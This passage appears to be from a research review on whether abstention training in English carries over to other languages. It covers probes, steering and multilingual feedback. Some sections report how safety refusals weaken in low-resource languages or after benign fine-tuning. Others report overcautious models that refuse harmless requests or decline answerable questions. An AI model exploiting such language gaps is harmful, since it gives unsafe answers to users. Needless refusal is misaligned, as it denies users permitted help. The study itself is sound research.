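Kyriakou and colleagues found that discrimination generally fell as languages became less closely related, while calibration depended more on whether the model was about equally accurate in the two languages. On MKQA with Qwen, the French probe had an AUROC of 0.82 in Spanish but only 0.64 in Japanese. Language distance cannot fully explain this gap, because the English probe reached 0.78 in Japanese. The Japanese results are also less certain, because a comparison with human annotators showed that the judge failed to recognize many correct Japanese answers.

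Simpler methods did better on those Japanese questions. *Sequence likelihood*, the length-adjusted probability the model gives to its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.81. A probe based on the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers had 0.83. Sequence likelihood needs no training in any language, yet it ranked answers better than the English probe in 14 of the 20 combinations of model, dataset and non-English language. It was usually much worse calibrated, but rescaling its scores could correct some of that. Each language therefore has a usable signal of its own, whether or not the English one transfers.

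A probe also works less well before the model has answered. At the end of the question, the English probes had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.71 on MKQA questions in other languages. This could matter for training, because a model that replies "I don't know" straight away has only this weaker signal to use. In the original version of R-Tuning, the model answers first and then says whether it is sure, so it could use the stronger signal at the end of the answer.

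### Knowing the answer in one language only

A probe could reach a high AUROC in another language even if it detected only whether the model knew the answer in English. Llama answered 38% of the MKQA questions correctly in English and 14% in Japanese. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, it knew 38 in English and that the 14 it knew in Japanese were all among them. Such a probe would give the same high score to all 38, including the 24 that the model did not know in Japanese, and a low score to the other 62. Counting ties as half, its AUROC in Japanese would be (62 + 12)/86, or 0.86, higher than either English probe achieved.

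The most revealing questions are those the model can answer in only one of the languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German, but answered wrongly in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. A probe that tracked knowledge in each language should give different results for the German and Hindi versions of this question.

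Datta and colleagues tested probes and other detectors in these five languages. When they trained and tested a detector in the same language, its performance often fell far less from English to the lower-resource languages than the model's accuracy did. But probes trained only on English worked poorly in other languages. This may be because the probes read only the final layer, where Xiao and colleagues also found weaker transfer.

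*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found that detectors also lost accuracy when moved between English and Arabic, in all six models tested. The detectors used layer-to-layer changes in hidden states and attention, along with the model's word probabilities, all rescaled separately in each language. The loss depended heavily on the model, and broadly multilingual models such as Aya did better than those built mainly for Arabic.

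What probes detect is also somewhat uncertain, even in a single language. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. If so, a probe might miss errors in which the model recalls something about the right subject but gives the wrong fact.

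### Having the signal and acting on it

A model may have an internal signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (*More Capable, Less Faithful*, 2026) compared this signal with models' responses in English, French and Greek. They translated 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions that lacked a necessary fact or contradicted themselves. In one, a town has 1,000 residents, but the problem later refers to "each of the 900 residents".

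One study trained probes to predict whether a problem was solvable from the hidden states of six models as they worked on it. A single probe trained on all of a model's test languages scored higher than separate probes for each language in all 16 comparisons, though not always significantly. This suggests that one direction in the hidden states can serve English, Greek and French. It is weaker evidence of transfer than a test in an unseen language, because the shared probe had Greek and French examples to learn from. The signal was clearer in English than in Greek, significantly so in four of the five models tested in both.

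Zoumpoulidi and colleagues then compared each reply with the probe's prediction and called the share that agreed the *faithfulness rate*. The standard prompt told the model to solve the problem, while the "aware" prompt also allowed it to say that the problem was unsolvable. The table gives the faithfulness rate on unsolvable problems under each prompt, in percent, written as standard → aware.

| Model | English | French | Greek |
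|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.1 → 76.2 | 25.3 → 79.1 | 28.7 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 → 77.3 | 53.2 → 81.5 | 53.5 → 83.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.9 → 79.6 | 52.4 → 81.9 | 50.6 → 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0 → 51.0 | 37.4 → 51.4 | 30.5 → 52.3 |
| French-Alpaca-8B | 33.0 → 43.4 | 30.8 → 55.8 | – |
| Krikri-8B | 37.5 → 41.3 | – | 27.3 → 55.6 |

With the standard prompt, Gemma's replies agreed with the probe on only about a quarter of the unsolvable problems in each of the three languages. When the prompt allowed Gemma to call a problem unsolvable, agreement rose to more than three quarters. The probe could therefore read a signal in each language, but Gemma's replies mostly did not reflect that signal until the prompt allowed this answer.

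The evidence for "less faithful" in the title is weaker. Across all problems and both prompts, Qwen3-4B was significantly less faithful in English than in the other languages, but Llama-3.1-8B was significantly more faithful in English. The differences for the other four models were not significant.

French-Alpaca is a version of Llama adapted to French, and Krikri is one adapted to Greek. With the aware prompt, each abstained more in the language it was adapted to than in English, on both unsolvable and solvable problems. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues interpret this as a lower threshold for abstaining in that language. A lower threshold could also explain the higher faithfulness rates, because the answers of a model that abstains more will more often match the predictions of a probe that usually predicts "unsolvable".

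A model can be right to decline a solvable problem. With the standard prompt, French-Alpaca solved fewer than 8% of the solvable problems, so declining many of them would have avoided a wrong answer. Most of these problems were unknown to the model, in the sense used for factual questions.

The same team separated the two signals more directly in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026), which did not compare languages. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model's reply would treat it as solvable. Across seven models, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means they are identical. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to 0, so the two signals are related but distinct.

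When Xiros and colleagues told Gemma that a problem might be unsolvable, the prediction about the reply changed alone in 34.6% of cases, and the prediction about solvability changed alone in 6.6%. The other models showed the same pattern, though the difference was not significant in Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt can therefore make a model abstain more while barely changing its internal signal, and English fine-tuning might do the same.

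### Connecting the signal to "sijui"

Even with a shared signal of not knowing, English training will produce correct abstentions in Swahili only if it teaches the model to abstain in response to that signal, rather than to something else that goes with wrong answers in English, such as an unfamiliar English name or a type of question. The model that declined most school mathematics problems after R-Tuning, including many it had been able to solve, had probably not learned to abstain in response to a general signal of not knowing, even if a probe could have found one.

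For the training to carry over to Swahili, the model's sense of not knowing must also lead it to say so in Swahili. If English training raises the probability of "I don't know" by changing the middle layers, where the model's representations of different languages are most alike, it may also raise the probability of the Swahili equivalent, "sijui". If the training mainly changes the final layers, where the model selects its words, it may affect only English replies.

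*Activation steering* could show which of these happens. Researchers edit a model's hidden states while it is running and observe how its replies change. They would start with a model trained to abstain only in English, and use English questions to find a direction w, of length 1, that points from known questions towards unknown ones. Then, while the model processed a Swahili question, they would make one of two edits at a middle layer:

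- **Add the signal:** h′ = h + s·w, where s is the size of the push.
- **Remove the signal:** h′ = h − (w · h − c)·w, where c is the average of w · h over all the Swahili questions. Every question then has the same value along w, so the model can't use that direction to tell them apart.

The results would depend on what the model had learned from its English training:

| What the training linked to abstaining | Adding the signal to known questions | Removing the signal |
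|---|---|---|
| The shared signal, in any language | More abstention in English and Swahili | The model becomes worse at declining the right questions in both languages |
| The shared signal, but only for English replies | More abstention in English only | The model becomes worse at this in English only |
| Some other feature of the questions | Little change in either language | Little change in either language |

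Researchers would need to repeat the edits with random directions of the same length, because any large change can disrupt a model. They should also repeat them on the model from before the abstention training, to find out what the training added. They should check, too, that w does not make the model refuse everything, including harmless requests that need no facts.

No published study appears to have tested steering across languages in a model trained to abstain in English. Xiros and colleagues used steering to improve abstention on mathematics problems, and they describe earlier work with conflicting results. Sanyal and colleagues (2025) found a direction that predicted solvability well, but steering along it didn't change the final answers. Lavi and colleagues (2026) chose directions by their effect on abstention rather than by a probe's accuracy, and could control whether the model abstained.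 The direction that gives the most accurate probe may therefore not be the one that affects the model's behavior, so researchers should test several.

The most informative questions would again be those that the model can answer in English but not in Swahili. When the model declined to answer one of these in Swahili, researchers could replace the value of w · h with its value from the English version. If the model was relying on the shared signal, it should stop saying "sijui" and give a wrong answer instead.

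## What other trained behaviours suggest

Developers also train models, mostly in English, to avoid toxic text and to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have tested both behaviours in other languages much more often than abstention. Like abstention training, this training teaches a model to hold back something it would otherwise have produced, so the results are indirect evidence about abstention to the extent that the behaviours are alike.

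### Toxic text

The most favourable result comes from Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used DPO to train six models on 24,576 pairs of English continuations, one toxic and one not. They then sampled 25 short continuations of each of a set of prompts, in 17 languages, that tend to draw out toxic text. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues updated under 2% of the weights in models of that size. Llama3-8B went from 64.2% to 20.1% and Aya-23-8B from 56.8% to 23.2%.

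Li and colleagues attribute the transfer of reduced toxicity to neurons that serve several languages. Using English data, they identified 36 neurons, out of mGPT's 196,608, that promote toxic words. Some of these neurons promoted words with similar meanings in several languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. English training lowered their activity in all 17 languages. When the researchers turned the 36 neurons down directly, without training, the average toxicity score fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

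Transfer was stronger in languages that mGPT represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by checking how often they could use a sentence's representation to find its English translation. That accuracy correlated with the fall in toxicity at 0.73, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. None of the 17 languages is low-resource, so the result may not extend to Swahili or Yoruba.

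A habit learned in English can therefore spread widely to other languages. But avoiding toxic text takes little more than a habit. A model can do it in every response without making a mistake, although its writing may suffer, as mGPT's did when it became somewhat less fluent. A model that always says "I don't know" is useless, so it has to learn when to say it.

### Refusals after training on different languages

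Refusing harmful requests is closer to abstention, because the model should refuse some requests and answer others. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) compared four sets of training data. They took versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused most harmful requests and used DPO to train them to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that still got an unsafe answer. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

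| Training data | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Eleven languages, no English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

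Training on English examples alone removed most of the unsafe answers in every language. But on the 70B model, 13.5% of answers in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian were still unsafe, and the lower-resource languages as a group had far more unsafe answers than with the full mix. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the full mix gave the lowest rates on both models, but their figures for the 8B model contradict this. Averaged over all 12 languages, 3.5% of its answers were unsafe with the full mix, compared with 2.5% with English alone and 2.1% with the mix without English.

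The full mix also had 12 times as many examples as the English set, so some of its advantage on the 70B model may come from the extra data. The 8B model allows a fairer comparison because it was also trained on each language separately, with equal amounts of data. Averaged over the 12 test languages, 2.5% of answers were unsafe after training in English, 3.5% after French and 20.8% after Latvian. English therefore looks like a good choice for a developer who can train in only one language, at least for European languages and for this model.

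Two features of the experiment make transfer more likely than it would be in a test of abstention. First, the models had gone through ordinary safety training before losing their refusals, so the English examples may have revived an old behaviour instead of teaching a new one. Second, the preferred response in every training pair was a refusal. The equivalent for abstention would be a training set in which the right reply is always "I don't know", which would reward the model for saying it but give it no practice in judging when to. The models' scores on multiple-choice exams barely changed, but those scores don't measure how often the models would refuse a harmless request.

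The experiment also bears on whether a model trained to say "I don't know" in English would say it in the user's language. After English-only training, the 8B model replied in the language of the question much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model still replied in the right language almost every time. A small model trained to abstain in English might likewise decline a Swahili question in the wrong language, and anyone who counted only refusals in Swahili would miss it.

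### Languages with far less text

Latvian has much more text online than Hausa or Twi. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the English refusal signal in four African languages. At a middle layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction r. They did the same in each African language to get a second direction, q, and calculated how much of r it contained:

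retained share = 100 × (r · q) / (r · r)

A share of 100% means that harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along r as they are in English. At 0% they don't differ along r at all, and at a negative share they differ in the opposite direction from English. The table gives the shares for direct translations of the English prompts.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
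| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Llama's figure for Swahili exceeds 10%. Prompts that native speakers had rewritten to fit local culture gave similar figures. Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training does not reliably carry over to these languages.

They also caution that the models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and that their developers had not trained them for safety in these languages. Models often break Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort the hidden states before any judgement of harm. The method shows correlations and can't prove that a missing signal caused a model's failure to refuse.

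Models of this size do refuse harmful requests less reliably in Somali than in English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests each in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of them in English but only 7% in Somali. Gemma-2-9B did best, refusing 100% in English and 60% in Somali.

A model can fail to refuse harmful requests even when its hidden states still distinguish them from harmless ones. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models of similar size in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, which included Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. The researchers then scored each prompt by how far its hidden state lay along a direction derived from ten high-resource languages. This score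 separated harmful from harmless prompts well above chance in every language, with an AUROC over 0.85 in most. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in the low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse.

That conflicts with the results for African languages. Both teams tested a Qwen2.5 model in Swahili and Amharic, where Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative shares. A negative share would normally go with an AUROC below 0.5. The teams used different prompts and layers, and a direction averaged over ten languages may be less specific to English than one taken from English alone. Settling the conflict would require running both methods on the same prompts.

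If Aziz and colleagues are right, the failure looks much like a badly set abstention threshold, and a developer could repair it with little labelled data. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the target language often improved a classifier based on their score. With 32 of each, a correction built on such a classifier widened the gap between the two refusal rates in the low-resource languages from about 34 to 54.5 points.

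Newer models vary a great deal. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models on 200 harmful requests and on versions of them in 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of the original English requests and 0.4% of the translated ones. Olmo-3.1-32B went from 0% to 13.7%, so testing only in English would have missed the problem. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). GPT-OSS-20B was safe in every language but also refused 31.8% of harmless requests worded like the harmful ones. That figure may be too high, since human experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. These results show that the collapse in small models is avoidable, but they don't isolate the effect of English training, because the developers may have used safety data in many languages.

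### Harmless fine-tuning can push refusals either way

Developers who train a model to abstain often fine-tune it later for something else, and even harmless data can change which requests it declines. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses unrelated to safety, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time. They then tested each model on 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of its fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of these requests that some of the models complied with, before → after fine-tuning.

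| Model | Fine-tuned in | Requests in English | Requests in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

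Fine-tuning on Hindi made Llama more compliant in English and less compliant in Hindi. Models with 3 to 4 billion parameters usually changed less, but Gemma-3-4B still complied with four times as many Portuguese requests after Portuguese fine-tuning as before. Refusals in English often changed least after English fine-tuning, so a developer who tunes and tests in English could conclude that fine-tuning is safer than it is. Hawkins and colleagues did not test the English-tuned models in the other languages, so their results don't directly measure transfer from English.

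Qwen's falling compliance may not be an improvement, because after fine-tuning it also complied with fewer harmless requests, which suggests that it was breaking down. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that would shift power, reports a more extreme case. Two models refused 86% and 48% of the requests in Swahili, compared with 8% and 18% in English, and the researchers dropped their Swahili responses as unusable. Working models can also be more cautious in Swahili. For example, sonnet-5 refused 26.4% of the requests in Swahili and 13.9% in English. A high rate of "sijui" could likewise come from caution or from breakdown.

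### How alike the two kinds of refusal are inside a model

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal directly, using 213 sets of four similarly worded English prompts. In each set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for a real person's private number. A model should answer the other two.

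For refusals due to ignorance and refusals due to harm, Son and colleagues took the average difference in hidden states between the prompts to decline and their answerable copies. In the six models tested, the resulting two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, so the models seem to use much the same mechanism for both. The directions became less similar in the last few layers, where ignorance was associated with words about what information is available, and harm with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues suggest that a model first selects a refusal and then selects the reason to give.

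The overlap is stronger in one direction than the other. A probe trained to tell harmful requests from their harmless copies also told the knowledge questions apart with 80–86% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A probe trained on the knowledge questions scored only 58–63% on the harmful requests. It may have learned to detect invented names, which would not help with a request about a real person.

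That possibility matters because every knowledge question the models were meant to decline is about something fictional or unsupported, which makes it unanswerable rather than just unknown to the model. Son and colleagues also kept only the sets on which all six models declined and answered as intended. The results therefore describe clear cases, and a question about a real but obscure poet may not trigger the same mechanism.

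The order of training may also matter. When Son and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests and then to admit ignorance, general ability and correct answers fell substantially, while the opposite order preserved both. Released chat models have usually had safety training already, so teaching them to admit ignorance would follow the less favourable order. However, the models Son and colleagues started with had also already had safety training.

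### Harm is much the same in Swahili, but knowledge is not

A model given 100 harmful requests in English and their Swahili translations should refuse all 100 in each language. In the earlier invented example with 100 factual questions, however, the model should decline 30 in English and 60 in Swahili. Equal rates on those questions would mean that it declines far too few in Swahili or far too many in English.

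Trained refusals have transferred worst to the languages where a model most needs to abstain. If a model's internal signal for not knowing weakened in Swahili, as Aziz and colleagues found the harm signal did, the model would decline less often where it makes the most mistakes. It might also decline more often. Llama-3 declined most of its Swahili reading questions whether or not the passage held the answer, perhaps because poor comprehension makes a model more likely to decline.

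For most requests, a harm label assigned in English still applies after translation, but harm varies somewhat between cultures. A slur or an extremist group may be notorious in one country and unknown elsewhere, and a model has to know about it to recognise the danger. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore replaced some details of the translated requests with local ones. On average, most models did not give unsafe answers more often to the localised requests than to the plain translations, although some failures appeared only with the local details.

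The same is not true of labels for whether a model can answer a question. In the example, if the 40 questions the model can answer in Swahili are all among the 70 it can answer in English, the translated English labels would be wrong for 30 questions, and each error would train the model to answer when it should decline. A developer can also reuse a set of harmful Swahili requests with any model, but has to identify the questions each model can't answer separately.

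## Asking the model for feedback in several languages

In multilingual feedback, a model comments on its own answer to a question in several languages, then decides whether to give the answer or abstain. A developer therefore doesn't have to find out in advance which questions the model gets wrong in each language. Because the procedure doesn't change the model's weights, its results can't show whether English abstention training carries over to other languages, but they do show how well a model can abstain in those languages without that training.

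### What existing methods lost outside English

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) first tested existing ways of deciding when to abstain. It used machine translations of two English multiple-choice tests, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description). The high-resource languages were Russian, German, Chinese, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Vietnamese. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada.

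With Aya-13B, an open model built for many languages, abstain accuracy (the share of decisions to answer or decline that were right) was up to 12.8 percentage points lower in the low-resource languages on MMLU, and up to 20.5 points lower on HellaSwag. Those figures cover seven methods, and the full comparison has nine:

- **Confidence:** use the model's probability for its answer, use the same probability after rescaling, or ask the model for a number.
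- **Prompting:** ask the model whether its answer is true, ask whether it needs more information, or translate the question into English and use the decision the model makes there.
- **Consistency:** two methods that check how stable the model's answer is.
- **Training:** instruction-tuning.

Of these methods, only instruction-tuning trains the model. With it, Aya scored 53.9% in high-resource languages and 40.4% in low-resource ones on MMLU (a slightly larger difference than the headline gap), and 55.9% and 46.6% on HellaSwag. Feng and colleagues don't say which language the tuning data were in, so this is not a test of English training either. The 20.5-point gap came from prompting methods, and a prompt working badly in Tamil doesn't show that fine-tuning fails to transfer.

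Some of the methods clearly failed. When asked in a low-resource language how confident it was, Aya gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so its confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

But part of the gap probably reflects how much Aya knew rather than how well it abstained. When Aya judged whether its own MMLU answers were true, its abstain accuracy was 41.0% in the high-resource languages and 33.7% in the low-resource ones. Feng and colleagues also report the share of given answers that were right, and the share of all questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, which together imply that Aya approved about 99% of its answers in both groups. If a model almost never declines, its abstain accuracy is essentially its ordinary accuracy, so this 7-point gap shows only that Aya got more questions wrong in the low-resource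 languages. The same explanation may apply to the 20.5-point gap this method had on HellaSwag, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to check.

### From a proposed answer to a decision

Multilingual feedback has three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. In each of three languages, it writes a paragraph on whether that answer is correct.
3. It reads the three comments and judges whether the proposed answer is true or false. If it says false, it abstains.

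One of Feng and colleagues' examples is a Chinese question about which method provides most of what is known about the Earth's core, mantle and lower crust. The options include measuring the magnetic field, drilling deep holes and studying seismic waves. The model wrongly answers drilling, then comments on this answer in Arabic, Slovak and Danish. The Arabic comment supports drilling. The Slovak comment is mostly nonsense about nuclear energy and a "polar thermal hydrocarbon layer". The Danish comment states that studying the magnetic field is among the most common methods. The model then judges its answer false and abstains.

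That was the right decision, although none of the comments identified seismic waves as the answer. Feng and colleagues think disagreement between comments is useful in itself. They had GPT-4 classify sets of comments and found that abstain accuracy was highest when the comments conflicted. Comments in related languages conflicted more often than those in the other variants they tried. Comments in a single language were much more likely to repeat each other.

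To choose the languages, they used Lang2vec, a database that describes languages by lists of numbers. It covers six attributes: syntax, geography, phonology, language family, sound inventory and an overall set of features. For languages ℓ and m, they calculate

d(ℓ, m) = (1/6) Σₐ [ vₐ(ℓ) · vₐ(m) ] / ( ‖vₐ(ℓ)‖ ‖vₐ(m)‖ )

where vₐ(ℓ) is the list for language ℓ on attribute a. They call d a distance and select the three languages with the lowest values. However, each term is a cosine similarity, which is highest when two languages are most alike, so the formula as printed would select the least related languages. They probably used 1 − d in practice, because most of their choices make sense. Bengali gets comments in Hindi, Telugu and Nepali, and Tamil gets Malayalam, Marathi and Kannada. Chinese gets Arabic, Slovak and Danish, perhaps because of gaps in the database.

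Feng and colleagues compared writing the comments in these related languages with three alternatives: using only the language of the question, using only English, and picking languages at random.

### How much the comments helped

The table gives abstain accuracy in percent, with the figure for high-resource languages before the arrow and the figure for low-resource languages after it. The first row shows whichever existing method did best in the low-resource languages.

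| Method | Aya-13B, MMLU | Aya-13B, HellaSwag | GPT-4, MMLU | GPT-4, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 60.9 → 60.7 | 62.6 → 56.0 | 76.4 → 62.1 | 53.8 → 57.6 |
| Comments in the question's language | 51.2 → 55.1 | 55.2 → 50.1 | 72.8 → 61.3 | 70.8 → 47.8 |
| Comments in English | 61.1 → 59.9 | 58.1 → 52.7 | 78.9 → 61.7 | 73.7 → 42.1 |
| Comments in random languages | 54.0 → 58.3 | 48.1 → 55.1 | 69.8 → 63.1 | 71.4 → 45.7 |
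| Comments in related languages | 63.1 → 63.5 | 60.3 → 57.7 | 78.5 → 67.8 | 72.2 → 59.2 |

Feedback in related languages gave the best low-resource score in all four columns. The improvement of up to 9.2% given in the abstract is relative. The largest gain over an existing method was 5.7 percentage points, from 62.1% to 67.8%, and the gains in the other three columns were between 1.6 and 2.8 points. The gaps of 12.8% and 20.5% are in percentage points, so the 9.2% improvement does not mean that the method closes nearly half of the larger gap.

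The control with random languages is the most useful comparison because it uses the same number of comments. Related languages did better than random ones by 2.6 to 13.5 points in the low-resource languages, so the improvement does not come merely from asking for three comments.

Abstain accuracy doesn't always show when a model declines too many questions. Feng and colleagues' other measures allow an estimate of how often Aya declined MMLU questions in the low-resource languages, but it is approximate because the measures are averages over seven languages.

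| Comments in | Unknown questions declined (%) | Known questions declined (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question's language | 62 | 57 | 5 |
| English | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Random languages | 76 | 75 | 1 |
| Related languages | 77 | 63 | 14 |

With feedback in randomly chosen languages, Aya declined known and unknown questions about equally often, so its decisions were hardly better than chance. Feedback in related languages helped it tell the two apart better, but it still declined nearly two thirds of the questions it could answer. Feng and colleagues argue that this much caution is desirable in languages where a model makes more mistakes. That is reasonable if errors do serious harm, but a user who gets "I don't know" to most answerable questions may stop using the model.

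Two simple comparisons make the result look weaker. Aya got only about 34% of these questions right, so a model that declined every question would have had an abstain accuracy of about 66%, slightly above the best method's 63.5%. When Aya used its own answer probabilities to decide whether to answer, it declined about 50% of unknown questions and 38% of known ones. This 12-point gap is almost as large as the one with related-language comments, and the method requires no comments.

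For GPT-4, the published figures don't allow the same calculation. Its scores rose further when Aya wrote the comments and GPT-4 only answered the questions. In the low-resource languages, abstain accuracy on MMLU rose from 67.8% to 71.5%, with the largest gain in Telugu (63.6% to 73.5%). In German it fell from 85.2% to 78.8%. A weaker model that handles Telugu better can therefore be a useful critic of a stronger one. But no test had Aya comment only in English, so some of the gain may come from adding a second model's comments, whatever their language.

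### Whether related languages are the right ones

Feng and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to compare ways of choosing the feedback languages. Its abstain accuracy in low-resource languages was highest when they chose languages using cultural groups from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They conclude that feedback in languages from related cultures helps most.

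Their lists of languages suggest another explanation. Each selection method fills 21 places, with three comments for each of seven low-resource languages. The last column below shows how many places went to high- or mid-resource languages, including English.

| Languages chosen by | Abstain accuracy (%) | Places with more text (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 53.2 | 14 |
| Phonology | 50.2 | 15 |
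| Language family | 49.4 | 7 |
| Geography | 47.1 | 6 |
| Average of the six attributes | 44.3 | 3 |
| Overall features | 44.2 | 4 |
| Syntax | 44.0 | 3 |
| The model's own suggestions | 43.6 | 0 |
| Sound inventory | 43.6 | 2 |

The scores closely follow the amount of text available in the comment languages. The cultural grouping chose Arabic, Hindi and Bengali for all seven low-resource languages. The phonological grouping still came second, even though it chose Chinese, Italian and Dutch for Tamil, which is hardly related to them. ChatGPT may have written better comments in languages it knew better.

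That can't be the whole explanation, because comments in English did worse than comments in related languages with both Aya and GPT-4. ChatGPT also didn't benefit from the most distant languages, which gave 41.8%. Testing the two explanations separately would require pairs of comment languages that are equally related to the question's language but differ in how much text the model was trained on.

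The content of the comments seems to matter. ChatGPT's score fell from 44.3% to 37.3% when Feng and colleagues translated the same comments into the related languages instead of having it write new ones in each. The number of comments also mattered, though the pattern is hard to explain. With randomly chosen languages, Aya scored 49.6% with two comments, 58.3% with three and 50.0% with four. The main experiments used three, so part of the reported performance may depend on that choice.

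The same study compared the model's decisions on parallel questions. It reports 74.5% overlap between questions declined in at least two of three related languages, compared with 48.1% for three unrelated languages. All three languages led to the same decision on only 23.1% of questions in the related group and 20.9% in the unrelated group, below the 25% expected if each decision were an independent coin toss.

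Some disagreement between languages is appropriate because a model knows different things in each, but some is noise. When Feng and colleagues generated the comments three times for the same MMLU questions, the decision stayed the same in 71–84% of cases, depending on the language. Using the English decision for every language is therefore risky, although it was the strongest existing method for GPT-4 in the low-resource languages.

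### CausalAbstain and the value of a comment

A comment can also mislead the model. Sun and colleagues designed CausalAbstain to use comments only when they have a large enough effect on the model's verdict. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes an answer, then judges three times, without any comments, whether it is true.
2. In each of three languages, the model writes three comments and gives a verdict after each, making nine verdicts.
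3. For each set of three verdicts, a program calculates p = eᵗ / (eᵗ + eᶠ), where t is the share that were "true" and f the share that were "false".
4. It calculates the *direct effect*, which is how far p without comments is from 0.5, and an *indirect effect* for each language, which is how far the comments moved p.
5. If no indirect effect is larger than the direct effect, the majority of the three verdicts without comments decides. Otherwise, the majority of the nine verdicts with comments decides.

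The measure of "how far" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x).

In one of their cases, the model is asked which practice is least likely to reduce bias in a survey, and it wrongly answers selecting people at random. Without comments, it judges this answer true once and false twice, which gives a direct effect of 0.0034. After the English and Italian comments, the verdicts split the same way, so both indirect effects are 0. After the Dutch comments, the model judges the answer true twice and false once, which gives an indirect effect of 0.0137. Because this exceeds the direct effect, the decision to abstain depends on the majority of the nine verdicts given after comments. Five are "false" and four are "true", so the model correctly abstains.

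With three verdicts at a time, however, comparing the effects never changes the decision. The table gives the effects for every combination in which most verdicts without comments were "true". Swapping "true" and "false" gives the effects for the other combinations.

| Verdicts without comments | Direct effect | Indirect effect if comments give 3 true | 2 true | 1 true | 0 true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
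| 3 true | 0.0285 | 0 | 0.0123 | 0.0513 | 0.1110 |
| 2 true, 1 false | 0.0034 | 0.0123 | 0 | 0.0137 | 0.0513 |

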